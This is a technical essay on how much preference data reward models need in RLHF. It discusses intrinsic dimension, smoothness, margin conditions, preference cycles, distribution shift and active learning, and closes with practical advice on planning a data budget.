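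Roughness in people's own preferences would be harder to fix, because better training cannot remove it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) reviews decades of research on how people form judgments, including evidence that they choose differently when the same odds are described as a "90% survival rate" rather than a "10% mortality rate". If two responses differ only in this kind of framing and have similar representations, $r^*$ itself changes sharply between them. Other context effects, such as the order in which an annotator reads two responses, don't make $r^*$ rough. The order is not part of either representation, so randomising it turns its effect into label noise.

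Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators' inconsistency was biased in particular directions in two datasets of human feedback. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved the mean rating by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The choice of annotators therefore affects which reward a model learns. But these figures don't measure how much preferences differ between similar responses, so they give no estimate of $\beta$. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

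A flip could also mean that the paraphrase moved the responses into a region with no training data. The evidence on this is mixed. In *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, a classifier using the Skywork model's raw activations barely separated flipped pairs from ordinary ones in the safety dataset, with an accuracy of 50.9%. Accuracy rose to 94.6% when the classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the activations as a small number of active features, so the flipped pairs do differ from ordinary ones. However, accuracy fell to 72.5% when Claude wrote the paraphrases instead of GPT-4o, so part of the difference was probably GPT-4o's style.

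### Responses the comparisons never reached

Coverage has a simple form when there is a fixed list of responses. In Luo and colleagues' estimation theorem, the bound on squared error is proportional to $1/\lambda_2$, where

$$\lambda_2=\min_{w}\;\frac{\sum_{i<j}\frac{n_{ij}}{n}(w_i-w_j)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},\qquad \sum_i w_i=0.$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons between responses $i$ and $j$, and $w_i$ can be read as the error in the reward of response $i$. The numerator is the squared error in reward differences, averaged over the comparisons, and the denominator is the total squared error in the rewards. When $\lambda_2$ is small, large errors in the rewards can cause little error in the reward differences between responses that annotators compared.

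With 100 responses, $1/\lambda_2$ is about 50 if annotators compare every pair equally often, and 99 if they compare every response with one common response. It rises to about 100,000 if they compare only neighbours in a chain, because small errors add up along the chain. The design changes the constant in the bound but not the exponent.

Real preference data have no fixed list of responses. Annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, so the comparisons form many thousands of separate groups. A reward model can connect these groups only through responses with similar representations. Coverage then depends on whether the comparisons include responses similar to those the model will score later.

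Li and colleagues measure this with a restricted $\chi^2$ divergence. Let $P_\pi$ be the distribution of responses that a policy writes and $P_0$ the distribution of responses in the comparisons. The divergence is defined by

$$1+\chi^2_Q=\sup_{f\in Q}\frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_{P_\pi}[f]\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[f^2]}.$$

If $f$ is the error in the learned reward, then the average error on the policy's responses is at most $\sqrt{1+\chi^2_Q}$ times the root-mean-square error on the comparison data.

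Li and colleagues restrict $f$ to a class $Q$ of smooth functions and networks so that small-scale differences between the two distributions count for less. But the restriction has no effect, because any smooth function too steep for $Q$ can be scaled down to fit without changing the ratio, and smooth functions can approximate any error. So $1+\chi^2_Q$ is the density ratio $P_\pi/P_0$ averaged over the policy's responses.

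The average density ratio can still be much smaller than the maximum. Suppose the policy mostly writes responses like those in the comparisons, but 1% of its responses come from a region that holds only one in a million of the comparison responses. The density ratio in that region is 10,000, but the average over the policy's responses is about 101, so the error grows by a factor of at most about 10.

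This gives a useful guarantee for mild optimisation. Suppose the comparisons use responses from the starting policy, and a developer picks the highest-scoring of $N$ new responses from the same policy. No response becomes more than $N$ times as likely, so the factor is at most $\sqrt N$. For $N=16$ and a root-mean-square error of 0.1, the chosen responses have an average error of at most 0.4. For $N=8{,}192$, the limit is about 9, which is too large to be useful.

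Reinforcement learning can go further and produce a policy that writes responses the starting policy almost never would. If the comparisons contain nothing like these responses, the factor is infinite and there is no guarantee.

A reward model can misjudge responses unlike its training data even when the intrinsic dimension of those data is low. Suppose that the training responses vary along 20 coordinates and that a 21st coordinate is always zero. The comparisons give no information about a linear head's weight on the 21st coordinate, so that weight keeps its initial value. If that value is 0.5 and the policy finds responses where the coordinate is 10, their scores rise by 5 even if people like them no better. More comparisons of the same kind would not correct this error.

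If anything, a lower $d$ leaves more room for such errors. At each point on a 20-dimensional manifold in a 4,096-dimensional space, 4,076 independent directions lead away from the training data. A policy may not be able to move along all of them, because it can only reach representations that correspond to some text. The manifold theorem doesn't guarantee that reward models will extrapolate well, though they sometimes do, as Wang and colleagues' mathematics model did on a general benchmark.

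### How clear preferences reduce regret

A policy does not need accurate rewards when the best response is far ahead of the others. Luo and colleagues express this as a margin condition. For any $t$ between 0 and 1/2, they consider the prompts on which the best response beats a given rival with a probability of at most $1/2+t$. The share of such prompts must be at most a constant times

$$t^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}.$$

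$\alpha$ measures how clear the preferences are. At $\alpha=0$, the condition places no restriction on the preferences. At $\alpha=1/2$, the share of close calls shrinks in proportion to $t$, and as $\alpha$ approaches 1, close calls disappear.

To see how this reduces regret, let $e$ be the squared error and choose a threshold $g$. If the reward errors on a prompt add up to less than $g$, the policy picks a response within $g$ of the best. It loses reward only when a rival is that close, which happens on a share of prompts of order $g^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$. The average loss from these prompts is therefore of order $g^{1/(1-\alpha)}$. Larger errors can occur on a share of at most about $e/g^2$ of prompts, and each costs at most a constant. Choosing $g$ to make the two losses equal gives a regret of order

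$$e^{1/(3-2\alpha)}.$$

The exponent rises from 1/3 at $\alpha=0$ towards 1 as $\alpha$ approaches 1. The result holds for any method of learning the reward, because it depends only on the squared error.

The exponent's starting value of 1/3 is too low. When the policy picks the response with the highest learned reward, it loses at most the sum of the errors on that response and on the best one. Averaging this sum over prompts gives a regret of at most $\sqrt{2e}$ without any margin condition, so the exponent is at least 1/2. Combining the same bound with the margin condition gives an exponent of $1/(2-\alpha)$. The table shows how much more data it takes to halve the guaranteed regret when $\beta=1$ and $d=20$, in which case squared error falls as $n^{-1/11}$.

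| Clarity, $\alpha$ | Exponent in Luo and colleagues | Data to halve regret | Sharper exponent | Data to halve regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 8.6 billion times | 0.50 | 4.2 million times |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 4.2 million times | 0.67 | 93,000 times |
| 0.8 | 0.71 | 43,000 times | 0.83 | 9,400 times |
| approaching 1 | 1 | 2,048 times | 1 | 2,048 times |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the margin condition constrains the gaps between true rewards, although Luo and colleagues present it as a property of high-quality datasets. Removing ambiguous pairs from the training data does not widen those gaps on new prompts, so filtering alone cannot raise $\alpha$.

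Wide reward gaps are also harder to estimate, because labels carry less information about the size of a large difference. In Luo and colleagues' bound on squared error, this raises one factor from about 4, if differences stay close to 0, to about 150, if they can reach 5.

To study label quality, Luo and colleagues reused the sine-based rewards from their earlier simulations. They selected between 10% and 80% of the training and validation comparisons and replaced the preference probability of each with a random value between 0.4 and 0.6. They then trained a network of depth 4 and width 64 and tested it on clean data. As the share of altered comparisons grew, regret rose and varied more between runs. Two other reward functions gave the same pattern.

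This experiment tests noisy labels but not the margin condition, because the true rewards on the test prompts never change. The noise mainly multiplies the number of comparisons needed by a constant factor. If half of the labels are close to coin flips, a preference probability of 0.88 becomes about 0.69. The better response still wins more often, so enough data would still reveal it. But the probability is only about half as far from 0.5, so the learner needs about four times as many comparisons. If 80% of the labels are close to coin flips, it needs about 25 times as many.

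With noisy labels, the squared error no longer falls to zero, even with unlimited data. If noise lowers the probability of preferring the better response from 0.88 to 0.69, the model would learn a reward difference of 0.8 instead of 2. In this setting, with two responses per prompt, it would still choose the better response every time.

Human labels are also least reliable on close pairs. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants judge the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. Choices they had first marked "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers tested models only on the "much better" pairs. Ten people are a small sample, but the Bradley–Terry model predicts inconsistency on close pairs, so this result is not evidence against the model. If someone prefers a response with probability 0.6, two independent judgments agree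 52% of the time, compared with 90.5% at a probability of 0.95.

### When no single reward fits

The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that one reward explains everyone's labels. This can fail even if each annotator is consistent. Suppose one annotator ranks three responses $y_1, y_2, y_3$ from best to worst, another ranks them $y_2, y_3, y_1$, and a third ranks them $y_3, y_1, y_2$. Two of the three annotators prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, two prefer $y_2$ to $y_3$, and two prefer $y_3$ to $y_1$. The pooled preferences form a Condorcet cycle.

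Dong, Yu and Poupart use a cycle with these probabilities in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. To give a response a two-thirds chance of winning, the Bradley–Terry model needs a reward difference of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The three differences around the cycle would then total 2.08, but reward differences around a closed loop always add up to zero. The best a reward model can do is give all three responses the same reward and predict 50% for every pair. Its log loss on each pair is then 0.057 higher than that of a predictor that uses the true pooled probabilities.

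The representation determines whether a reward model's inputs preserve the cycle. Dong and colleagues describe the three responses with two binary features, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. If an embedding keeps only the first feature, $y_1$ and $y_3$ have the same representation and must receive the same reward. Keeping both features separates all three responses, so the preferences still form a cycle among their representations.

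They split the excess loss exactly into two parts. Let $\bar p$ be the pooled preference probability for a pair of responses, and let $\tilde p$ be the average of $\bar p$ over all pairs that the embedding cannot tell apart from that pair. Then

$$\text{excess loss}=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,\tilde p)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p\,\|\,\sigma(\Delta r))\big],$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\Delta r$ is the learned reward difference. The embedding loss, on the left, measures the information that the embedding discards. The agreement cost, on the right, measures how far the remaining preferences are from fitting any single reward. The split is exact because the reward takes the same value wherever the embedding does.

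In the example, the one-feature embedding makes $\tilde p$ equal to 1/2 for every pair. The embedding loss is 0.057 per pair and the agreement cost is zero. Using both features reduces the embedding loss to zero but raises the agreement cost to 0.057, so the total is unchanged.

Dong and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the excess loss:

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar p-\tilde p)^2\big]+\frac{\ell_\delta^2}{2}\,\bar P^\delta,\qquad \ell_\delta=\ln\frac{1+2\delta}{1-2\delta}.$$

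$\bar P^\delta$ is the probability that three randomly drawn responses form a cycle in which each response beats the next with probability at least $1/2+\delta$. Cycles that contain a very one-sided pair get less weight. The bound applies to rewards whose predictions are no more extreme than $\tilde p$ on any pair.

The proof uses the fact that the three errors in the reward differences around the closed loop must add up to a total set by the cycle, so they cannot all be small. In the example with both features, the lower bound is 0.012. The true excess loss is 0.038 when responses are drawn independently, in which case a third of the pairs contain the same response twice.

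Dong and colleagues experimented on one artificial dataset and three real ones. They converted people's ratings of jokes (Jester) and rankings of types of sushi (Sushi) into comparisons. The third real dataset, MT-Bench, contains human judgments of chatbot responses in multi-turn conversations. For the real datasets, they used embeddings from a pretrained sentence encoder and varied the number of dimensions. As the number of dimensions rose, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose in every dataset.

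The theory does not explain why the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. If the larger embedding contains everything in the smaller one, as the theory assumes, the reward head can ignore the additional coordinates and produce the same scores as it would with the smaller embedding. The total loss then cannot rise as dimensions are added, given an exact fit and unlimited data. The minimum may come from how Dong and colleagues fitted the rewards, for example if gradient descent stopped before reaching the best fit. A smaller embedding can also do better when the number of comparisons is limited, but this is ordinary overfitting and would happen even without cycles.

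They also examined repeated rounds of training a reward model and shifting the policy towards high-scoring responses. The embedding error grows if those responses are the ones the embedding describes worst. In a ten-round simulation, the total excess loss increased. Dong and colleagues prove that this process can settle only when all remaining responses have the same reward. However, their update omits RLHF's usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so the shift continues as long as any rewards differ.

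The agreement cost is a limit on what a single reward can achieve with unlimited data. It does not determine how fast a reward model approaches that limit. The best-fitting reward gives each response the score that reproduces its average chance of beating another response to the same prompt. If every annotator's preferences are smooth, this average is smooth too, and so is the best-fitting reward. With the other premises in place, the excess loss is then roughly

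$$A+C\,n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)},$$

where $A$ is the smallest possible agreement cost and $C$ is a constant. Cycles raise the floor $A$ but leave the exponent unchanged.

The size of $A$ for typical preference data is unknown. The jokes and types of sushi each had enough raters to estimate the pooled probabilities. An ordinary preference dataset has one label for most pairs and rarely includes all three pairs among three responses. To measure $A$, developers would need many annotators to compare every pair within small groups of responses to the same prompt.

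## What intrinsic dimension implies for preference data budgets

A learning rate tells a team how much more data a given improvement will take. If squared error falls as $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$, halving it multiplies the number of comparisons by

$$2^{\,1+d/(2\beta)}.$$

| Reward | Data to halve squared error | Fall in error from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of coordinates | 2 times | 90% |
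| $d=2$, $\beta=1$ | 4 times | 68% |
| $d=5$, $\beta=1$ | 11 times | 48% |
| $d=15$, $\beta=1$ | 362 times | 24% |
| $d=20$, $\beta=1$ | 2,048 times | 19% |
| $d=15$, $\beta=3$ | 11 times | 48% |

The bottom row matches the row for $d=5$ because only the ratio $d/\beta$ enters the formula. A team that has measured $d$ but knows nothing about $\beta$ can't tell whether it needs 11 or 362 times as much data.

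### Why low dimension is not enough

Most published estimates of $d$ for language models lie between about 10 and 30. Dimensions in this range reduce the required number of comparisons from a number with hundreds of digits to a far smaller one, but they still don't explain why modest datasets work. With $d=20$ and $\beta=1$, going from 100,000 comparisons to the 26 million used for the largest Skywork models would reduce squared error by only 40%.

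Something else must be helping, and greater smoothness is one candidate. With $\beta=3$ and $d=20$, halving the error takes 20 times as much data, and the learner fits a quadratic with 231 coefficients in each region. Reducing that to 4 times as much data would require $\beta=10$, and the learner would then have to fit a ninth-degree polynomial in 20 variables, with about 10 million coefficients, in each region. Smoothness can therefore provide some of the help, but probably not all of it.

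The other candidates are a reward that depends on a few features the model already recognises, and a reward that is nearly a weighted sum of coordinates because of pretraining. In both cases, $d$ has little effect on how many comparisons the model needs.

### Why an exponent cannot set a budget

A team that knew the exponent exactly would still need to know the constant to calculate a budget. Suppose squared error is $C\,n^{-1/11}$, the rate for $d=20$ and $\beta=1$, and the target is 0.05. The team needs 2,048 comparisons if $C$ is 0.1, 4.2 million if $C$ is 0.2, and 8.6 billion if $C$ is 0.4. Uncertainty about $C$ has a larger effect on the number of comparisons when the rate is slow. At a rate of $1/n$, doubling $C$ only doubles that number.

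Nobody knows $C$ for a real reward model, and the constants in the theorems are too loose to use in its place. The only practical way to estimate $C$ is to train on some data and measure the error.

### How much data reward models use

Recent datasets differ in size by a factor of several hundred. *RightDiff* (2026) trains a generative reward model, which writes out a judgment instead of producing a score, on 55,000 comparisons from a pool of about 109,000. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) combines public datasets into 148,211 comparisons and trains on about 100,000 of them. Wang and colleagues used 15 million forum comparisons, and Liu and colleagues selected 26 million comparisons.

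Builders generally report small gains from size alone. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) fitted accuracy on helpfulness data with the formula

$$0.72+0.007\log\frac{P}{10^{11}}+0.015\log\frac{n}{80{,}000},$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters. If the logarithms are natural, doubling the data adds one percentage point. The same paper found quite different curves on a dataset of summaries, so a formula fitted to one kind of data may not carry over to another.

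Wang and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments also show how little a hundredfold difference in dataset size can matter. Without forum pretraining, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 63.3%, 63.2% and 66.2% on a test of human preferences after training on datasets of about 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 comparisons, respectively. The three datasets also differ in content and quality, so these figures are not a learning curve.

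Label quality mattered more than the number of comparisons in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Adding 12 million uncurated comparisons did not improve on their starting model, while adding curated ones kept raising the score. After training on about 290,000 curated comparisons, an 8-billion-parameter model outscored the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Both kinds of data came from the same public sources, so a difference in $d$ probably doesn't explain the result.

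Many of the labels that Liu and colleagues discarded seem to have been wrong more often than right. Adding the reversed comparisons to the 26 million raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. If the discarded labels had been random, reversing them would have made no difference.

Liu and colleagues also measured how much a model improves when annotators get more help with each label. The model scored 71.0 before the new labels were added. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also had guidance on what to look for in each comparison, and 3.2 points under a full protocol that included search engines and other tools. Some of a budget may therefore be better spent on labeling more carefully than on collecting more labels.

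Annotators can also supply more than a binary choice. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses the strength of each preference, which it infers from agreement between annotators. It matched the final score of an ordinary Bradley–Terry model on the benchmark RewardBench 2 with about 30% fewer pairs. However, measuring agreement takes more than one label per pair, so the method may not reduce the total number of labels.

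### Synthetic comparisons from a latent space

If representations have low intrinsic dimension, a method that works directly in those few dimensions should need fewer human judgments. *Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025) tries this by generating new comparisons without writing new text. The method starts with 1,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, and takes a 4,096-coordinate representation of each response from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

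A variational autoencoder is a network that learns to compress each representation into a code of 16 numbers and then reconstruct it. Adding a little noise to a code and decoding it produces a new vector close to the original. The new vector keeps the original's label as preferred or rejected. A small network then learns the reward from both the original and synthetic pairs.

To test the result, Tao and colleagues used each reward model to pick the best of 16 responses, and a stronger reward model scored the picks. The average score rose from 1.43 with the original data to 2.20 with eight times as many pairs. Adding noise directly to the 4,096 coordinates gave only 1.46. Generating new responses as text raised the score of a fully fine-tuned model from 1.49 to 1.93, although those responses were labelled by a reward model trained on more than 100,000 comparisons.

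Tao and colleagues never varied the length of the code, so the fact that 16 numbers are enough doesn't show that $d$ is low. Another of their tests suggests that much of the gain depends on how the autoencoder uses the labels, and that compression alone achieves little. The autoencoder has separate final layers for encoding preferred and rejected responses, and its training pushes the two groups of codes apart. With four times as many pairs, this design scored 1.96, while a version that used the same layers for both groups scored 1.47, barely above the original 1.43.

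Tao and colleagues' theory doesn't rely on a low dimension either. It bounds the excess loss by a term proportional to $\sqrt{D/n}$, with $D=4{,}096$, plus a bias from imperfect reconstruction. They conclude that synthesis is guaranteed to help above about 66 original comparisons, but the last step of the derivation reverses an inequality. The bias shrinks more slowly than the sampling error as $n$ grows, so the bound guarantees a benefit only below about 66. Synthesis helped at every sample size they tried, from 100 to 50,000 comparisons, and the bound does not explain this.

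A more informative test would vary the code length, for example from 2 to 256. If the gain levelled off near an independent estimate of $d$, that would be some evidence that intrinsic dimension matters here.

### Active learning in a subspace of the weights

Active learning reduces the number of labels needed by requesting only those likely to be informative. Choosing them requires estimating the model's uncertainty, which is computationally demanding for a neural network. A layer connecting 64 units to 64 others has 4,096 weights, and fully describing the uncertainty about them takes a matrix with about 17 million entries.

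Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, shrink the matrix to 40,000 entries by letting the weights move in only 200 directions. They find these directions from a short initial training run. After each answer, an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for updating an estimate as measurements arrive, revises the estimate of the weights and its uncertainty. The learner then asks the question with the highest expected information gain.

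They tested the method on 12 simulated control tasks, such as walking and navigating a maze, with 60 questions per task and labels drawn from a Bradley–Terry model. The method predicted preferences at least as well as four other ways of tracking uncertainty, and ran about five times as fast as an ensemble of networks. On labels from many different people, none of the methods predicted preferences well.

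These 200 directions are in the space of weights, so they are an example of $p$, not $d$. Zhou and Biyik varied the number of directions, which changes the learner but not the data. Because 60 binary answers cannot determine 200 unknown numbers, the method must also depend on its starting point and prior assumptions. Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the method would work for reward models the size of large language models.

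### Choosing which responses to compare

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute et al., 2026) applies active learning to a language model with 9 billion parameters. For each prompt, the model writes 16 responses. A hundred small networks on top of the reward model predict the preference for every pair, and the algorithm requests a label for the pair on which their predictions vary most. It updates the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels.

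With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched a conventional one that used 200,000 labels collected in advance. A larger reward model supplied the labels in place of people. Asghari and colleagues project that a million labels with this method would match a billion with the conventional one, but they get this thousandfold reduction by extrapolating fitted curves far beyond the data.

The curves are power laws, and the projected savings imply that the new method's exponent is roughly twice the conventional method's. Both methods start from the same language model and prompts, so the original responses have the same $d$. The faster rate must come from how the new method collects and uses data, including constantly updating the policy and choosing informative pairs. The exponents also describe the policy's win rate, not the squared error in the theorems.

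A simpler strategy is to generate $N$ responses, find the best and pair it with one of the others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, analyse how this changes what the reward model learns. If the rejected response is an independent draw, the learned reward of a response that beats a share $F$ of the alternatives is about $(N-1)\ln F$, plus a constant. The reward gap between responses at the 80th and 40th percentiles is then 0.69 for $N=2$ and 10.4 for $N=16$. Wider gaps make estimation errors less likely to reverse the order.

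The drawback is that a large $N$ produces few comparisons between mediocre responses. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, $N=2$ was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than $N=8$. With real prompts and a linear head on a frozen model, Pukdee and colleagues found no such advantage for $N=2$. In that setting, 2,048 comparisons with $N=16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 with $N=2$.

Whether this saves any labels depends on how annotators find the best response. A pairwise tournament among 16 responses takes 15 judgments, because each judgment eliminates one response. Pukdee and colleagues state that it needs at most $\log_2 N$, or four for $N=16$, but that is the number of rounds. At 15 judgments each, the 2,048 comparisons would require 30,720 judgments, nearly four times as many as the 8,192 they replace. The strategy saves labels only if an annotator can pick the best of 16 almost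 as easily as the better of two. The rate for a linear head does not depend on $d$, so the result provides no evidence about the effect of $d$.

In *Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the language model builds a tree of responses that share their opening text and then branch, instead of generating each response independently. GPT-4 labelled about 20,000 pairs of each kind for three tasks. Policies trained with the tree-based reward models won 65% of comparisons against policies trained with reward models based on independent responses. The text to be judged was also about a fifth shorter, because annotators can skip the shared opening.

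Qiu and colleagues' theory comes closer to intrinsic dimension than the others. They divide responses into $M$ groups and analyse how similar the rewards within each group become. In one case, they assume that the remaining variance falls as $M^{-\alpha}$. On a $d$-dimensional manifold with a $\beta$-smooth reward, $\alpha$ would be $2\beta/d$. But they did not measure $\alpha$, and where they predict an advantage for trees, it is only a logarithmic factor that leaves the exponent unchanged.

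### Planning a budget

A team can learn more from a pilot dataset than from any estimate of $d$. It should set aside some prompts for testing, shuffle the rest once, and train on nested subsets, for example the first sixteenth, the first quarter and all of them. No test prompt should appear in the training data, so the team needs to check for overlap when a dataset combines several sources. In *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, removing overlapping prompts eliminated 2,245 of the 24,806 comparisons reserved for a final check.

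The curve to fit is $A+Bn^{-a}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons and $A$ is the floor on the log loss. When each subset is four times the size of the one before, the ratio of successive drops in loss is $4^a$, whatever the floor. For example, if the losses are 0.600, 0.560 and 0.535 at 6,250, 25,000 and 100,000 comparisons, the drops are 0.040 and 0.025, so the ratio is 1.6 and $a$ is 0.34. The next drop should be $0.025/1.6$, or about 0.016, which gives a loss of 0.519 at 400,000.

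Suppose the middle loss had been 0.565, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The exponent would fall to 0.11 and the implied $d/\beta$ would rise from about 4 to 16, but the predicted loss at 400,000 comparisons would change only from 0.519 to 0.509. A short learning curve can therefore help a team decide whether to pay for the next 300,000 comparisons, even though it provides very little information about the exponent or the loss at 40 million. More subsets and repeated training runs make the fit more reliable, and predicting the largest run from the smaller ones is a useful check.

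The floor needs to be estimated carefully. Tao and colleagues also trained on subsets of different sizes, but they fixed the exponent at 1/2 and used the loss of a model trained on 100,000 comparisons as the floor. This floor is too high because that model could still improve with more data, so the remaining error at 50,000 comparisons looks smaller than it is. Having several people label the same test pairs gives an independent estimate of how much they disagree.

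Next, the team can train a linear head on the frozen representation, which takes little compute and can use the same subsets. If the linear head does about as well as full fine-tuning, the reward is probably close to a weighted sum of coordinates, and more data should help at a rate that doesn't depend on $d$. If the linear head levels off while full fine-tuning keeps improving, the network is learning new features, and the team should use the fine-tuning curve to plan its data budget.

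Published results suggest that simple heads often do well. With 1,000 comparisons, Tao and colleagues' small network on frozen representations scored 1.43, against 1.49 for full fine-tuning, and on a summarisation dataset it scored higher than full fine-tuning, at 0.78 against 0.69. Asghari and colleagues found that replacing the linear head with a deeper one did not improve their conventional methods, although they also trained the network beneath it. Pukdee and colleagues' linear head had 4,096 weights and learned useful scores from 2,048 comparisons. The $D/n$ bound guarantees little with so few comparisons, so only some of the 4,096 directions can have mattered much.

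The pilot should also compare adding prompts with adding responses per prompt. With 24,000 comparisons, a team could label one pair for each of 24,000 prompts, or all six pairs among four responses to each of 4,000 prompts. The first design covers more topics, while the second shows more of how responses to the same prompt differ and gives annotators only 16,000 responses to read instead of 48,000. The pilot should therefore give both designs the same budget, rather than the same number of comparisons, and test them on prompts that neither has used. The better design may change as the dataset grows, because whichever kind of variation the data cover less well will limit the model.

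An estimate of $d$ can help a little with these decisions, but a team that measures $d=20$ still can't tell whether halving the error takes 2,048 times as much data, 20 times or only twice. The representations are more useful for deciding what to label. The team can cover the policy's responses with balls in representation space, find the balls that contain no labelled response, and collect its next comparisons there, where the reward model has to extrapolate.
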